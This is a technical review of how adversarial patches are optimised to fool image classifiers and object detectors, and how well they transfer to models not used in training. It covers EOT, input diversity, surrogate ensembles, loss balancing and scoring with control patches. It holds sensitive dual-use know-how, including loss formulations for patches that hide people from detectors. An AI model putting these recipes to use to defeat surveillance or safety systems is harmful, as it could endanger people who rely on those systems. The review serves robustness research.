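# Ensemble, Meta-Learning and Augmentation Methods for Transferable Adversarial Patches

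## What a transferable adversarial patch is and how its success is scored

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, printed on paper or pasted in digitally, whose pixels are optimised to make a computer-vision model name the wrong object or miss one. Patches are a kind of adversarial example, an input built to make a neural network fail. Most adversarial examples change the whole image by amounts too small to notice, but a patch changes only one area, with no limit on how visible the change is, so anyone can print it and stick it on something.

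Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a sticker of this kind in *Adversarial Patch*. The image classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. Once the sticker was on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was a universal patch, meaning one patch optimised to work on many images.

VGG16 was also one of the models that Brown and colleagues had used to make the sticker. Optimising a patch takes gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would change a model's output, and computing them directly requires full access to the model. A model whose gradients train the patch is a surrogate model. A held-out model has no part in training or selecting the patch and serves only to test it. If the patch works on a held-out model without further optimisation there, it transfers. Researchers call scores on the surrogates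 white-box results and scores on the held-out models black-box results. (In security research "black-box" is a wider term. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, also count attacks that send queries to the target model.)

### What classifiers and detectors output

A classifier takes an image and returns one probability per class. An object detector must locate an unknown number of objects, so it returns a set of boxes. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) attacks the detector YOLOv2, which divides the image into a grid and makes five predictions per cell. Each prediction contains a box's position and size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for each class. For a 416 by 416 pixel image, the grid is 13 by 13, which gives 845 candidate boxes.

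Most candidate boxes are useless, so the detector first drops those with low confidence. It then applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box where several overlap heavily and deletes the rest as duplicates. To hide a person, a patch has to push every box on that person below the confidence threshold, because one remaining box is enough for a detection.

Thys and colleagues trained some patches to lower the objectness score and others to lower the score for "person". YOLOv2 still detected 26% of the people it had found before when they used the objectness patch, and 78% when they used the class-score patch. Patches that lowered the class score also tended to make the detector label people as another class, and one such patch looked like a teddy bear. Thys and colleagues note that this kind of patch should transfer less well to a detector whose training data contain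 no teddy bears.

*Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces how three broad families of detectors developed. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region and refine its box. One-stage detectors such as SSD, RetinaNet and the YOLO series are faster because they skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes densely across the image.

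*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, the first of the transformer-based detectors. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called object queries, usually far more than there are objects in the image. Each slot draws on the whole image and on the other slots, then returns either a box with a class or "no object". Training matches each real object to exactly one slot, which discourages duplicate boxes and removes the need for non-maximum suppression.

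These categories have since blurred, as YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are one-stage detectors that also work without non-maximum suppression. The division is still useful for judging transfer, and *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts its 48 test detectors into 25 one-stage, 15 two-stage and 8 transformer-based models. A patch that transfers from one YOLO version to the next has transferred only between similar detectors. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

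The quantity a patch is trained to minimise depends on the detector's architecture. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, trained patches on 28 detectors. They minimised the highest objectness score for YOLOv7, the highest class score for YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR, and a sum over two output branches for YOLOv10.

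### The universal patch objective

Write *f* for the surrogate model, *x* for an image and *p* for the patch. Let A(x, p) be the image that results from pasting *p* into *x*, and let L be a loss that is low when the attack succeeds, for instance the highest objectness score left in the image. With N training images, the universal patch is the *p* that minimises

(1/N) · Σ L( f( A(xᵢ, p) ) ) + λ · TV(p)

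where the sum runs over the images x₁ to x_N.

The procedure is ordinary neural-network training with the roles swapped. The model's weights stay frozen. At each step the optimiser pastes the current patch into a batch of images, runs the model, computes the loss and follows the gradient back through the model and the paste operation to the patch's pixels, which are the only thing it changes. Averaging over images is what makes the patch universal, since a pattern that depends on one particular background gains little on the others. Brown and colleagues also averaged over random positions, sizes and angles, a technique called expectation over transformation. (They maximised the probability of "toaster" where the formula above minimises a loss, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

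The second term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(p) = Σ √( (p[i,j] − p[i+1,j])² + (p[i,j] − p[i,j+1])² )

where the sum runs over pixel positions (i, j). A plain grey square has a total variation of zero, and a fine black-and-white checkerboard has a very large one. Without this term the optimiser is free to settle on something close to coloured static. Wang and colleagues explain why that is a problem outside the computer: a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between adjacent pixels, so a noisy pattern may not survive being photographed. The weight λ sets how much smoothness counts. Smoothness has a price on screen, because the best smooth patch can at most equal the best patch overall in raw attack loss.

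### Why a patch overfits its surrogate

The objective includes only the model *f*, so the optimiser will use whatever lowers the loss on *f*, including quirks that no other model shares. *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measured the result by retraining the patch of Thys and colleagues on one detector at a time. On its scale, 100 means an undisturbed detector and lower scores mean a stronger patch. A patch trained on YOLOv3 lowered YOLOv3's score to 14, while seven other detectors averaged 57.

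An adversarial example that fools its surrogate but not held-out models closely resembles a model that does well on its training data and badly on new data. In the analogy that Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) draw in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, the adversarial example corresponds to the model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, the held-out models to the test data, and transfer to generalisation. For a universal patch, Huang and colleagues observe, the training sample consists of both images and models. This sample is usually very lopsided. Theirs had 614 images but only one model, so such a patch should generalise much better to new photographs than to new detectors.

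The analogy also suggests remedies. Huang and colleagues borrow a standard bound from learning theory, in which the gap between training and test error grows with the complexity of what is being fitted and shrinks with sample size, roughly as √(log c / N), where *c* measures complexity and *N* is the sample size. One can therefore add surrogates, create random variants that serve as additional surrogates, or restrict the patch.

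Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formalise the analogy for image classifiers in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*. For an adversarial example *z*, L_E(z) is the average loss it causes on the surrogates, and L_P(z) is the expected loss it causes over the whole distribution of models. Loss here is the classifier's error, so the attacker wants it high. Let *z* be the example that maximises L_E and *z\** the one that maximises L_P. The shortfall in transfer, L_P(z\*) − L_P(z), is at most twice the largest gap between L_P and L_E. This is because L_P(z\*) exceeds L_E(z\*) by at most one gap, L_E(z\*) is no larger than L_E(z) since *z* maximises L_E, and L_E(z) exceeds L_P(z) by at most one gap.

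The analogy is weaker for models than for images, though. Learning theory usually assumes independent samples, but Yao and colleagues point out that surrogates are not independent, since developers train them on similar data for similar tasks. Five versions of YOLO, for example, are far from five independent samples. Their bound therefore worsens as the surrogates become more dependent on one another. Their main theorem also assumes that the surrogates and the target come from the same space of models, whereas the interesting test for a patch is often an architecture unlike any of the surrogates. And their experiments used small perturbations spread over whole images, not patches. The theory supports using more surrogates, and more varied ones, but doesn't predict how much this will help against a given detector.

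The term "held-out" also needs care, because a detector whose architecture was not used to train the patch may still share the surrogate's training dataset. This was the case in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026), which therefore describes its own transfer test as grey-box.

### Scoring a patch

The most common score is the detector's mean average precision (mAP) under attack, and a lower mAP means a stronger patch. mAP is the standard accuracy measure for detectors. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a real object's box enough. This overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and the threshold is often 0.5. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects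 that the detector finds. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as this threshold changes, and mAP is its mean over all classes. NeuroBench's *COCO mAP* describes a stricter version that averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

Detectors' scores before a patch is applied differ between papers. Huang and colleagues treat a detector's own predictions on unpatched images as the correct answers, so every detector starts at 100. Bayer, Becker and colleagues score against the dataset's annotations with the stricter version, and their detector starts at 59. A patched score of 40 would therefore be a drop of 60 points in the first case but only 19 in the second.

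Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which the patch has the intended effect. That effect varies between papers, and two success rates are comparable only if their definitions match. Brown and colleagues counted a success when an image was labelled "toaster". In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition for detectors, the share of real objects that no longer have a correct box. They argue that both ASR and mAP can overstate success. Lian and colleagues define ASR as the relative fall in a detector's accuracy, which is one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score.

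Neither score separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the object. Researchers can separate them with a control patch, which is a grey, white or random-noise square of the same size in the same place. For example, a hypothetical detector might score 80 mAP on clean images, 40 when everyone in them wears a certain patch, and 65 when a grey square replaces that patch. Covering then accounts for 15 of the 40 points lost, and the adversarial pattern accounts for the other 25. If the grey square had lowered the score to 45, covering would account for 35 points and the pattern for only 5, but the reported drop would still be from 80 to 40.

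This subtraction can change the ranking of real results. Huang and colleagues tested a grey square alongside Thys and colleagues' patch, which was trained on YOLOv2. In the table, the covering effect is 100 minus the grey square's score, and the adversarial effect is the grey square's score minus the patch's score.

| Detector | Grey square (mAP) | Trained patch (mAP) | Covering effect | Adversarial effect |
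|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (surrogate) | 67.8 | 5.7 | 32.3 | 62.1 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 80.7 | 18.1 | 19.3 | 62.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 81.9 | 43.4 | 18.1 | 38.5 |
| SSD | 72.1 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.8 | 39.3 | 38.3 | 22.5 |

The patch's pattern lowered mAP far more on YOLOv5 than on Faster R-CNN. The total drop was larger on Faster R-CNN, but a blank square alone lowers that model's mAP by 38 points. The pattern lowered mAP as much on YOLOv3-tiny, a held-out model, as on the surrogate.

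The split is a convention and depends on the control. Bayer, Münch and colleagues found all 28 of their detectors sensitive to one particular mid-grey, and they suspect this is because training routines commonly pad images with that shade. A control in that colour would exaggerate the covering effect and make the patch look weaker than it is. Bayer, Becker and colleagues average over eleven shades of grey, which takes their detector from 59 to 52, and attribute only the further drop below 52 to the patch. The natural control for a classifier is different. Brown and colleagues used a picture of a real toaster to check that the sticker did more than put a toaster in the scene.

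Papers still score transfer in different ways. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses the relative drop from reference patterns, which averages about 0.37 across YOLO detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) uses mAP itself, on seven detectors and two datasets.

Three questions apply to any technique meant to improve transfer. The first is how much it gains on held-out models, compared with the same patch size and test images without the technique. The second is how much computing it needs. Each training step on a single surrogate takes one forward and one backward pass, so five surrogates of similar size need about five times as much computing. The third is how much strength the patch loses on the surrogate. Some loss is likely in principle, because a patch optimised perfectly for one model could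 not lower its training loss on that model by also targeting others. However, optimisation is never perfect, and a patch can overfit its training images as well as its surrogate, so a technique may improve results on both the surrogate and held-out models, as Huang and colleagues report for theirs.

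## Random transformations and the first patches trained on several classifiers (2017–2019)

The universal patch objective averages a loss over images. In 2017, researchers added averages over random changes of pose and lighting and over several surrogate models. They first averaged over poses because adversarial examples tend to stop working when the camera moves, not to make patches transfer between models.

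### Expectation over transformation

The usual way to make an adversarial example starts from one fixed image *x* and a target class *ŷ*. The optimiser looks for an image x′ close to *x* that maximises log P(ŷ | x′), the log-probability that the classifier assigns to the target. A small rotation or a change of size is often enough to undo the result. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put those changes inside the optimisation. They choose a distribution T of transformations *t*, such as rotations, rescalings and changes of brightness, and maximise

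E[ log P( ŷ | t(x′) ) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, *d* measures how different the two images look, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. They named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). Brown and colleagues took it over for patches and left out the second term, since a patch may look like anything.

T usually contains infinitely many transformations, so the optimiser cannot compute the average exactly. It draws K of them afresh at each step and uses

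(1/K) · Σ ∇ₚ log P( ŷ | A(tₖ(p), x) )

as an estimate of the gradient, where A(tₖ(p), x) is the image *x* with the transformed patch pasted in. Each transformation has to be differentiable. Rotating, rescaling and brightening a patch all qualify, because every pixel of the result is a weighted sum of the original pixels plus a constant, or Mp + b in matrix form. The chain rule then multiplies the gradient at the transformed pixels by the transpose of M, which hands each pixel's share back to the patch pixels it came from. All K gradients therefore end up in the upright coordinates of the patch, and the optimiser can average them pixel by pixel.

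Here is one step with three samples and invented numbers. The optimiser draws an upright patch, the same patch rotated by 20 degrees, and the same patch at half size. For two of the patch's pixels, the table gives the gradient of the target's log-probability and the resulting change with a step size of 0.1.

| | Upright | Rotated 20° | Half size | Mean | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.02 |
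| Pixel B | +0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

If the optimiser had used only the upright patch, pixel B would have changed more than pixel A. Brightening pixel B helps in that pose but hurts in the other two, so averaging over all three leaves it unchanged. Three samples give a noisy estimate, but each step draws three new ones, so the noise largely averages out over hundreds of steps.

EOT can take a lot of computation for a single image, because K samples need K forward and backward passes. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged over batches of 40 rendered poses and reused up to 80% of each batch because computing new poses was slow. A universal patch gets the same averaging with almost no extra computation, because it needs a batch of different images at every step anyway. In *Code from Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues draw a new position, size and angle for each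 image in the batch.

Athalye and colleagues used the method to alter 1,000 photographs so that a classifier would assign each one a randomly chosen target class. They tested each photograph under 1,000 random combinations of scale, angle, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier chose the target class 96.4% of the time, against 0.01% for the unaltered photographs. It chose the target class 83.4% of the time for 200 altered computer-rendered objects, seen from any angle. They also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs, and a baseball, which it labelled "espresso" in 59 of 100.

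All these results come from Inception v3, the same network whose gradients were used to optimize the objects. They show that an adversarial object can fool that network from different viewpoints, but the experiments didn't test whether it also fools other classifiers.

### Four classifiers for training and a fifth for testing

Brown and colleagues used five networks (Inception v3, ResNet50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19) trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained and tested one kind of patch on a single network. They trained another on all five and averaged its success over the same five. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four of the networks and tested it on the held-out fifth. The control was a picture of a real toaster. They measured success at a range of patch sizes, using 400 random test images for each size and placing the patch at random in each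 image.

The success rate depended heavily on the patch's size. Brown and colleagues found that white-box patches already succeeded very often when they covered 10% of the image, while the real toaster did poorly by comparison. They note that a patch must be much larger to work on any image, at any position and on an unseen network than to work on a single image and a single known network. They also tested a printed patch on Demitasse, a third-party image-recognition app for phones. The patch transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

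Their published code prints a few exact figures, all for a round patch half as wide as the image, which covers about a fifth of its area. VGG19 classified 14 of 16 images as "toaster" with a patch trained on the other four networks. Xception did so for 15 of 16 with a patch trained on Xception itself. With the picture of a real toaster as the patch, Inception v3 did so for 1 of 16.

Fourteen out of sixteen is a striking result for a network that took no part in the training, but the evidence is limited. A sample of 16 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 98%. Unlike the original experiment, the code draws its test images from the same small pool as its training images. VGG19 is also very similar to VGG16, one of the surrogates, with three more layers. Transfer between the two is much easier than transfer to an unrelated design, so a fair reading is that a large patch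 transferred to a closely related network.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the four surrogates or EOT's random transformations improved transfer. No patch trained on a single network was tested on a different one, and every patch was trained with EOT.

Training a patch on all five networks for 1,000 steps took 63 minutes, a modest amount of computing by present standards, with each step visiting every network. For the black-box test, the code updates the patch on each surrogate in turn, which is roughly equivalent to optimizing their average loss. This average may favor whichever model is easiest to fool. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) later suggested that this had happened with a patch trained on two YOLO detectors.

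### Input diversity and translation-invariant gradients

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used random transformations with the stated aim of improving transfer. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* starts from an analogy with overfitting. Developers often resize, crop or rotate training images at random so that the classifier does not memorise them. Xie and colleagues applied similar random transformations to the image under attack.

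Input diversity modifies a standard iterative attack, which repeatedly changes every pixel of an image by a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's error. Before each gradient computation, with probability *p*, usually 0.5, the attack enlarges the 299 by 299 pixel image to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330 by 330, placing the picture at a random offset. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. In tests, resizing with padding gave better transfer than rotation or flipping.

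Xie and colleagues list how input diversity differs from EOT. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to make attacks on a known model robust to transformations, while input diversity is meant to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. Input diversity also uses a single random version of the image at each step instead of averaging over several, so it takes about as much compute as the plain attack.

The gains on held-out classifiers were large. The table shows mean success rates, counting any wrong label as a success. In the rows with one surrogate, the held-out models are three other ordinarily trained networks. In the last row, Xie and colleagues trained on six of seven networks and tested on the seventh, and the figures average over all seven choices of held-out network.

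| Surrogate | White-box, plain attack | White-box, input diversity | Held-out, plain attack | Held-out, input diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 11.8% | 28.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 17.6% | 49.2% |
| Six networks | 96.7% | 90.9% | 25.1% | 50.8% |

With one surrogate, the technique did not reduce success on the surrogate itself. With six, it doubled held-out success but lowered white-box success by about six percentage points. Raising the probability *p* increases held-out success and reduces white-box success, with the smallest white-box loss per held-out gain when *p* is low. The gains were much smaller against networks whose training data included adversarial examples. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, success on one such network rose only from 3.3% to 5.5%.

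Xie and colleagues hypothesize that networks trained on the same dataset may draw similar boundaries between classes. An example that still fools the surrogate after small transformations sits well inside the wrong region, so if the boundaries are similar, it is more likely to fall on the wrong side of another network's boundary too.

Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, aimed at classifiers with built-in defences. These seemed to base their decisions on different parts of an image than ordinary classifiers do, so an attack fitted to the regions that matter to the surrogate would miss. Their remedy was to maximise a weighted sum of the losses over shifted copies of the image,

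Σ wᵢⱼ · J( Tᵢⱼ(x′), y )

where J is the classifier's error on the true label *y*, Tᵢⱼ shifts the image by *i* and *j* pixels, and larger shifts get smaller weights. With shifts of up to seven pixels in each direction there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing 225 gradients per step would be very slow.

The shortcut works because convolutional networks respond in nearly the same way to an image and to a slightly shifted copy. If the gradient at a shifted image is about the same as the gradient at the original, the 225 gradients can be treated as copies of one gradient, each moved by a few pixels. Their weighted sum is then the same as that one gradient blurred with a 15 by 15 kernel. The attack therefore computes one gradient, blurs it and takes its step, with almost no extra computation.

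Blurring the gradients usually raised success against eight defended classifiers by 5 to 30 percentage points. The best result, an average success rate of 82% across the eight defences, came from using four surrogates and combining the blur with input diversity and momentum, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one. Without the blur, the average was 62%. On undefended classifiers, the blur improved most results but needed a smaller kernel, which fits the explanation that it mainly helps when the surrogate and the target rely on different regions of the image.

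Neither group tested a patch. They changed each pixel by at most 15 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice, and computed a new perturbation for every image. A universal patch is clearly visible and is made to work across many images, so the percentages above cannot be used to estimate how the techniques would affect a patch's performance.

There are also reasons to expect smaller gains. A patch trained at random positions already averages over shifts far larger than seven pixels. Blurring mostly adds smoothness, which the total variation term also supplies. Input diversity overlaps less with ordinary patch training, because it resizes the whole picture with the patch in place, while EOT as Brown and colleagues apply it moves and resizes only the patch. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) cites one attack on face recognition that applied Xie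 and colleagues' transformations to the image with the patch attached, but gives no separate figure for how much the transformations contributed. Huang and colleagues later measured the effect of augmentation directly on patches for detectors in *T-SEA*.

*The Scissors Effect* (2026) found that even on whole images, resizing can help or hurt the attack, depending on the surrogate. With surrogates trained to resist attack, leaving input diversity on by default can weaken the attack, and an evaluator may then overestimate a target model's robustness.

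### Does surviving a change of viewpoint help with a change of model?

EOT makes a patch robust to changes in viewpoint, but a patch that works from many angles on one network may not transfer to others. To show that EOT also improves transfer, researchers would have to train two patches of the same size on the same surrogate and images, one with random transformations and one without, and compare them on a held-out model. None of the patch experiments described so far includes that comparison.

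The closest evidence from patches comes from *PatchAttack* (2020), which used Brown and colleagues' method with VGG19 as the only surrogate. It made one patch, covering 9% of the image, for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The patches produced the target class 98.2% of the time on VGG19, but 0.0% on ResNet50, 1.7% on DenseNet121, 0.1% on ResNeXt50 and 0.1% on MobileNet-V2. If that implementation kept the published method's random transformations, then EOT on a single surrogate gave almost no targeted transfer.

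The same experiment included untargeted patches, which only have to cause some error. They cut VGG19's accuracy to 0.2% and left the other four networks between 56% and 65%. Because there was no control patch, it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss in those four networks reflects transfer and how much came simply from covering 9% of the picture.

Pintor and colleagues added surrogate models by training ten patches, each for a different target class, on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet together. They used random rotations and shifts during training, then applied the patches to 5,000 images. The table compares the three experiments.

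| Experiment | Surrogates | Patch area | Targeted success, surrogates | Targeted success, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, code | ResNet50, Xception, Inception v3, VGG16 | about 20% | not printed | 87% (VGG19, 16 images) |
| *PatchAttack* | VGG19 | 9% | 98% | 0–2% |
| Pintor and colleagues | AlexNet, ResNet18, SqueezeNet | 5% | 26–61% | 0.3–11% |

Every row uses random transformations, yet success on held-out models ranges from zero to 87%, so something other than EOT accounts for most of the spread. The rows also differ in patch area, the number of surrogates, and how closely the surrogates are related to the held-out model, and these experiments cannot separate the effects of these factors.

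Pintor and colleagues' patches affected the held-out networks more than the headline rate shows. On GoogLeNet, the target class ranked first in 9% of cases but was in the top five in 33%. On Inception v3, the figures were 11% and 32%. On three networks trained with adversarial examples, the target ranked first in at most 0.5% of cases. As a control, Pintor and colleagues also tested all 127 models with random patches. Accuracy with random patches closely followed clean accuracy, but the optimised patches disrupted that relationship, so the pattern mattered as well as the area covered.

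Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) reported a more favourable result in *BB-PATCH*. They trained patches with EOT on one ImageNet classifier at a time, estimating the gradients from changes in the loss, and the patches worked as well on other classifiers as on the one used for training. Accuracy fell from 64–68% to 34–36% for every pairing of ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNet, including each network with its own patch. This evenness is suspicious, because a pattern that exploits one network should work best on that network, whereas covering part of the image would hurt all of them to a similar degree. Kumar and colleagues used no control patch, so covering could be the main cause of the drop. They also did not train a patch without EOT for comparison.

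Patches trained on a single surrogate model can transfer well to some target models. *APRICOT* (2019) tested patches designed to make an object detector report an object of a chosen class. The patches succeeded 23% to 50% of the time on the detector they were trained on (the white-box setting). On other detectors, success ranged from almost zero to nearly the white-box level, with the highest transfer from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet. This suggests that the choice of surrogate and target affects transfer more than the training recipe does.

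There is some evidence that averaging over transformations itself improves transfer, but only for faint perturbations of whole images. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) modified an attack with input diversity to average over ten random resizings per step instead of one. This moderately improved targeted transfer from ResNet-50 but required about ten times as many gradient computations. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), increasing the number of samples from one to five improved transfer substantially, while increasing it further to ten helped only marginally. However, the randomness there came from a surrogate that processes the image with a diffusion model, not from varying the pose.

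EOT plausibly gives patches some transferability too, because a pattern that must survive rotation and shrinking cannot depend on exact pixel alignment, and depending on it is one way to overfit a surrogate. But no one measured the size of this effect on patches in this period, and *PatchAttack* suggests that it is small for a chosen target class and a single surrogate. Training with EOT is therefore a reason to expect a patch to work under a moving camera, but very little evidence that it will work on a different model.

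### What a wide range of transformations costs

EOT optimizes a patch's fixed number of pixels to work under many conditions. Athalye and colleagues found that a wider distribution of transformations required a larger perturbation. For instance, an adversarial example that tolerates rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller visible change than one that also tolerates shifts and rescaling. If the distribution is wide enough, no solution exists, as in their extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

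Making a patch work under a wider range of transformations either lowers its success rate or requires a larger patch. Making the patch more visible cannot offset this, since its pixels can already take any value. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, measured this trade-off on ResNet50. They made patches for 100 target classes under restricted ranges of angle, size or position, then tested them over the full range on 512 images each. ResNet50 was both the surrogate and the test model, so the experiment shows how well patches work in different poses but not whether they transfer to other models.

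Patches trained on a wider range of rotation angles had a higher average success over all angles but a lower peak. Fendley and colleagues suggest that different parts of a patch compete at particular angles, and that training over many angles pushes each part towards a pattern that works tolerably at every angle but not especially well at any. If a paper tests its patches only upright, the patch trained on the narrowest range will therefore tend to score highest, but a moving camera could reverse the ranking.

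Fendley and colleagues compared random patch placement with placement on the most and least salient parts of each image, where salience measures how much the pixels influence the classifier. They concluded that training at random positions loses little, so there is no need to work out the best place for the patch. Their figures support this for some positions and contradict it for others. Some target classes are much harder to produce than others, so they reported results for groups of classes separately.

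| Target classes | Test position | Patch trained at random positions | Patch trained for that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 15 | Most salient | 89.7% | 88.8% |
| Middle 15 | Least salient | 76.7% | 88.5% |
| Hardest 15 | Most salient | 42.7% | 47.5% |
| Hardest 15 | Least salient | 23.8% | 49.7% |

On the most salient part of the image, a patch trained at random positions does about as well as one trained only for that location, at least for the middle group. On the least salient part, its success rate is 12 points lower for the middle group and 26 points lower for the hardest classes, where the location-specific patch succeeds twice as often. Training at random positions therefore reduces success mainly when the object the classifier relies on remains in view and the patch has to outweigh it rather than cover it.

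Size mattered more than angle or position. Patches trained at large sizes held up better when shrunk than patches trained at small sizes did when enlarged, perhaps because a pattern with many pixels depends less on any one of them. Training on a broad range of sizes can be a sound choice. Brown and colleagues used widths from a tenth of the image to all of it, and they recommend a very wide range as a default in a code comment. However, success still depended on patch size whatever the training range. On ResNet50, it dropped sharply once the patch was narrower than about 30% of the image, which for a square patch means less than 9% of its area. Pintor and colleagues' patches, at 5%, were well below that threshold. Size may therefore partly explain both their low success on held-out models and the 87% on VGG19, where the patch filled a fifth of the picture.

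## Training on several object detectors at once: the first mixed results (2018–2020)

The classifiers that Brown and colleagues combined all return probabilities for the same 1,000 classes, which makes their losses easy to average. Object detectors, however, differ in the kind and number of outputs they produce. By 2019 researchers were training patches on more than one detector, but in the broadest early comparison, a patch trained on YOLOv2 alone did better on average than the patches trained on each of the three ensembles.

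### Why detectors are hard to fool and their losses hard to average

A detector makes thousands of decisions about each image. For a 640 by 640 pixel image, YOLOv2 has 2,000 candidate boxes. Faster R-CNN produces about 20,000 candidate regions, according to *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). *DPATCH* also reports that Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker had no effect on Faster R-CNN. To hide an object, a patch must suppress every box on it, and *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of overlapping boxes in the hundreds or thousands.

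The attacker also has to decide which score to lower. For one-stage detectors, Wu and colleagues lower the score for "person". For Faster R-CNN, they lower the first stage's objectness scores and leave the second stage out of the loss. Summing the two losses therefore combines person scores with objectness scores, which are different quantities.

The quantities can also differ greatly in size. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) used detectors' training losses to try to change an object's label to another. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large as Faster R-CNN's. With equal weights, the optimiser can lower the total most easily by reducing YOLOv3's loss and leaving Faster R-CNN's largely unchanged.

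To fix this, they weight each detector's loss by the average loss divided by that detector's own loss. If the two losses are 60 and 1, the average is 30.5 and the weights are about 0.51 and 30.5, so each detector contributes 30.5 to the total. The table shows success rates at the smallest perturbation size they tested.

| Weights | Faster R-CNN (surrogate) | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | Mean of five held-out detectors |
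|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27.9% | 91.5% | 9.8% |
| Balanced | 71.1% | 85.7% | 27.9% |

Balancing the losses lowered success on YOLOv3 by six percentage points but nearly tripled it on the held-out detectors. Cai and colleagues computed a faint perturbation for each image, so the gain may be a different size for patches. But adding unequal losses causes the same problem whatever the attack changes in the image.

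### AdvPatch and an early claim of near-perfect transfer

Most of the later work on hiding people starts from the patch of Thys and colleagues, which other researchers named AdvPatch and used as a baseline. Its loss has three terms:

L = L_obj + α · L_nps + β · TV(p)

L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up each patch pixel's distance from the nearest colour a printer can reproduce. TV is total variation. The weights α and β were found by trial.

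At each training step, Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, added noise, and varied its brightness and contrast. They then placed it on every person that YOLOv2 detected in a batch of photographs, always at the same position relative to the person's box. The method needs no human annotations because YOLOv2's own detections determine the placement. A control patch of random noise left YOLOv2 detecting 87% of the people, while AdvPatch reduced this to 26%, so most of AdvPatch's effect came from its pattern. AdvPatch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, and they suggested that training on several architectures at once might improve this.

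A year earlier, Liu and colleagues had reported results that seemed to make ensembles unnecessary. They put a 40-by-40-pixel patch in the corner of the image and trained it to make the detector report only the patch. A patch trained on YOLO lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1 to 1.7, and one trained on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's from 65.7 to 0.02.

Such a small square in a corner hides very little of the image, so occlusion is unlikely to explain these drops. Some of the numbers are still odd. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN lowered YOLO's mAP more than the targeted patch trained on YOLO itself, which left it at 1.85. In another row, the reported mean is 0.00 although the class scores average about 3.4. The patches in the two larger studies that followed transferred much less well.

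### Four detectors and three ensembles

Wu and colleagues trained patches on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 and R50-FPN, which both use a ResNet-50 feature extractor. R50-C4 proposes regions from features at a single resolution, while R50-FPN uses several resolutions. The researchers also retrained all four detectors from scratch to test whether a patch still works when the architecture stays the same but the weights change. The retrained copies have "-r" after their names.

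The patches were optimised on 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a standard detection dataset. For each detector, the loss is

Σ max( Sᵢ + 1, 0 )²

where Sᵢ is the score of candidate box *i*, and a positive score means a detection. Boxes with scores of 2, 0 and −3 contribute 9, 1 and 0. The optimiser therefore spends no effort on boxes that are already well below the threshold. AdvPatch's loss, by contrast, depends only on the single highest box.

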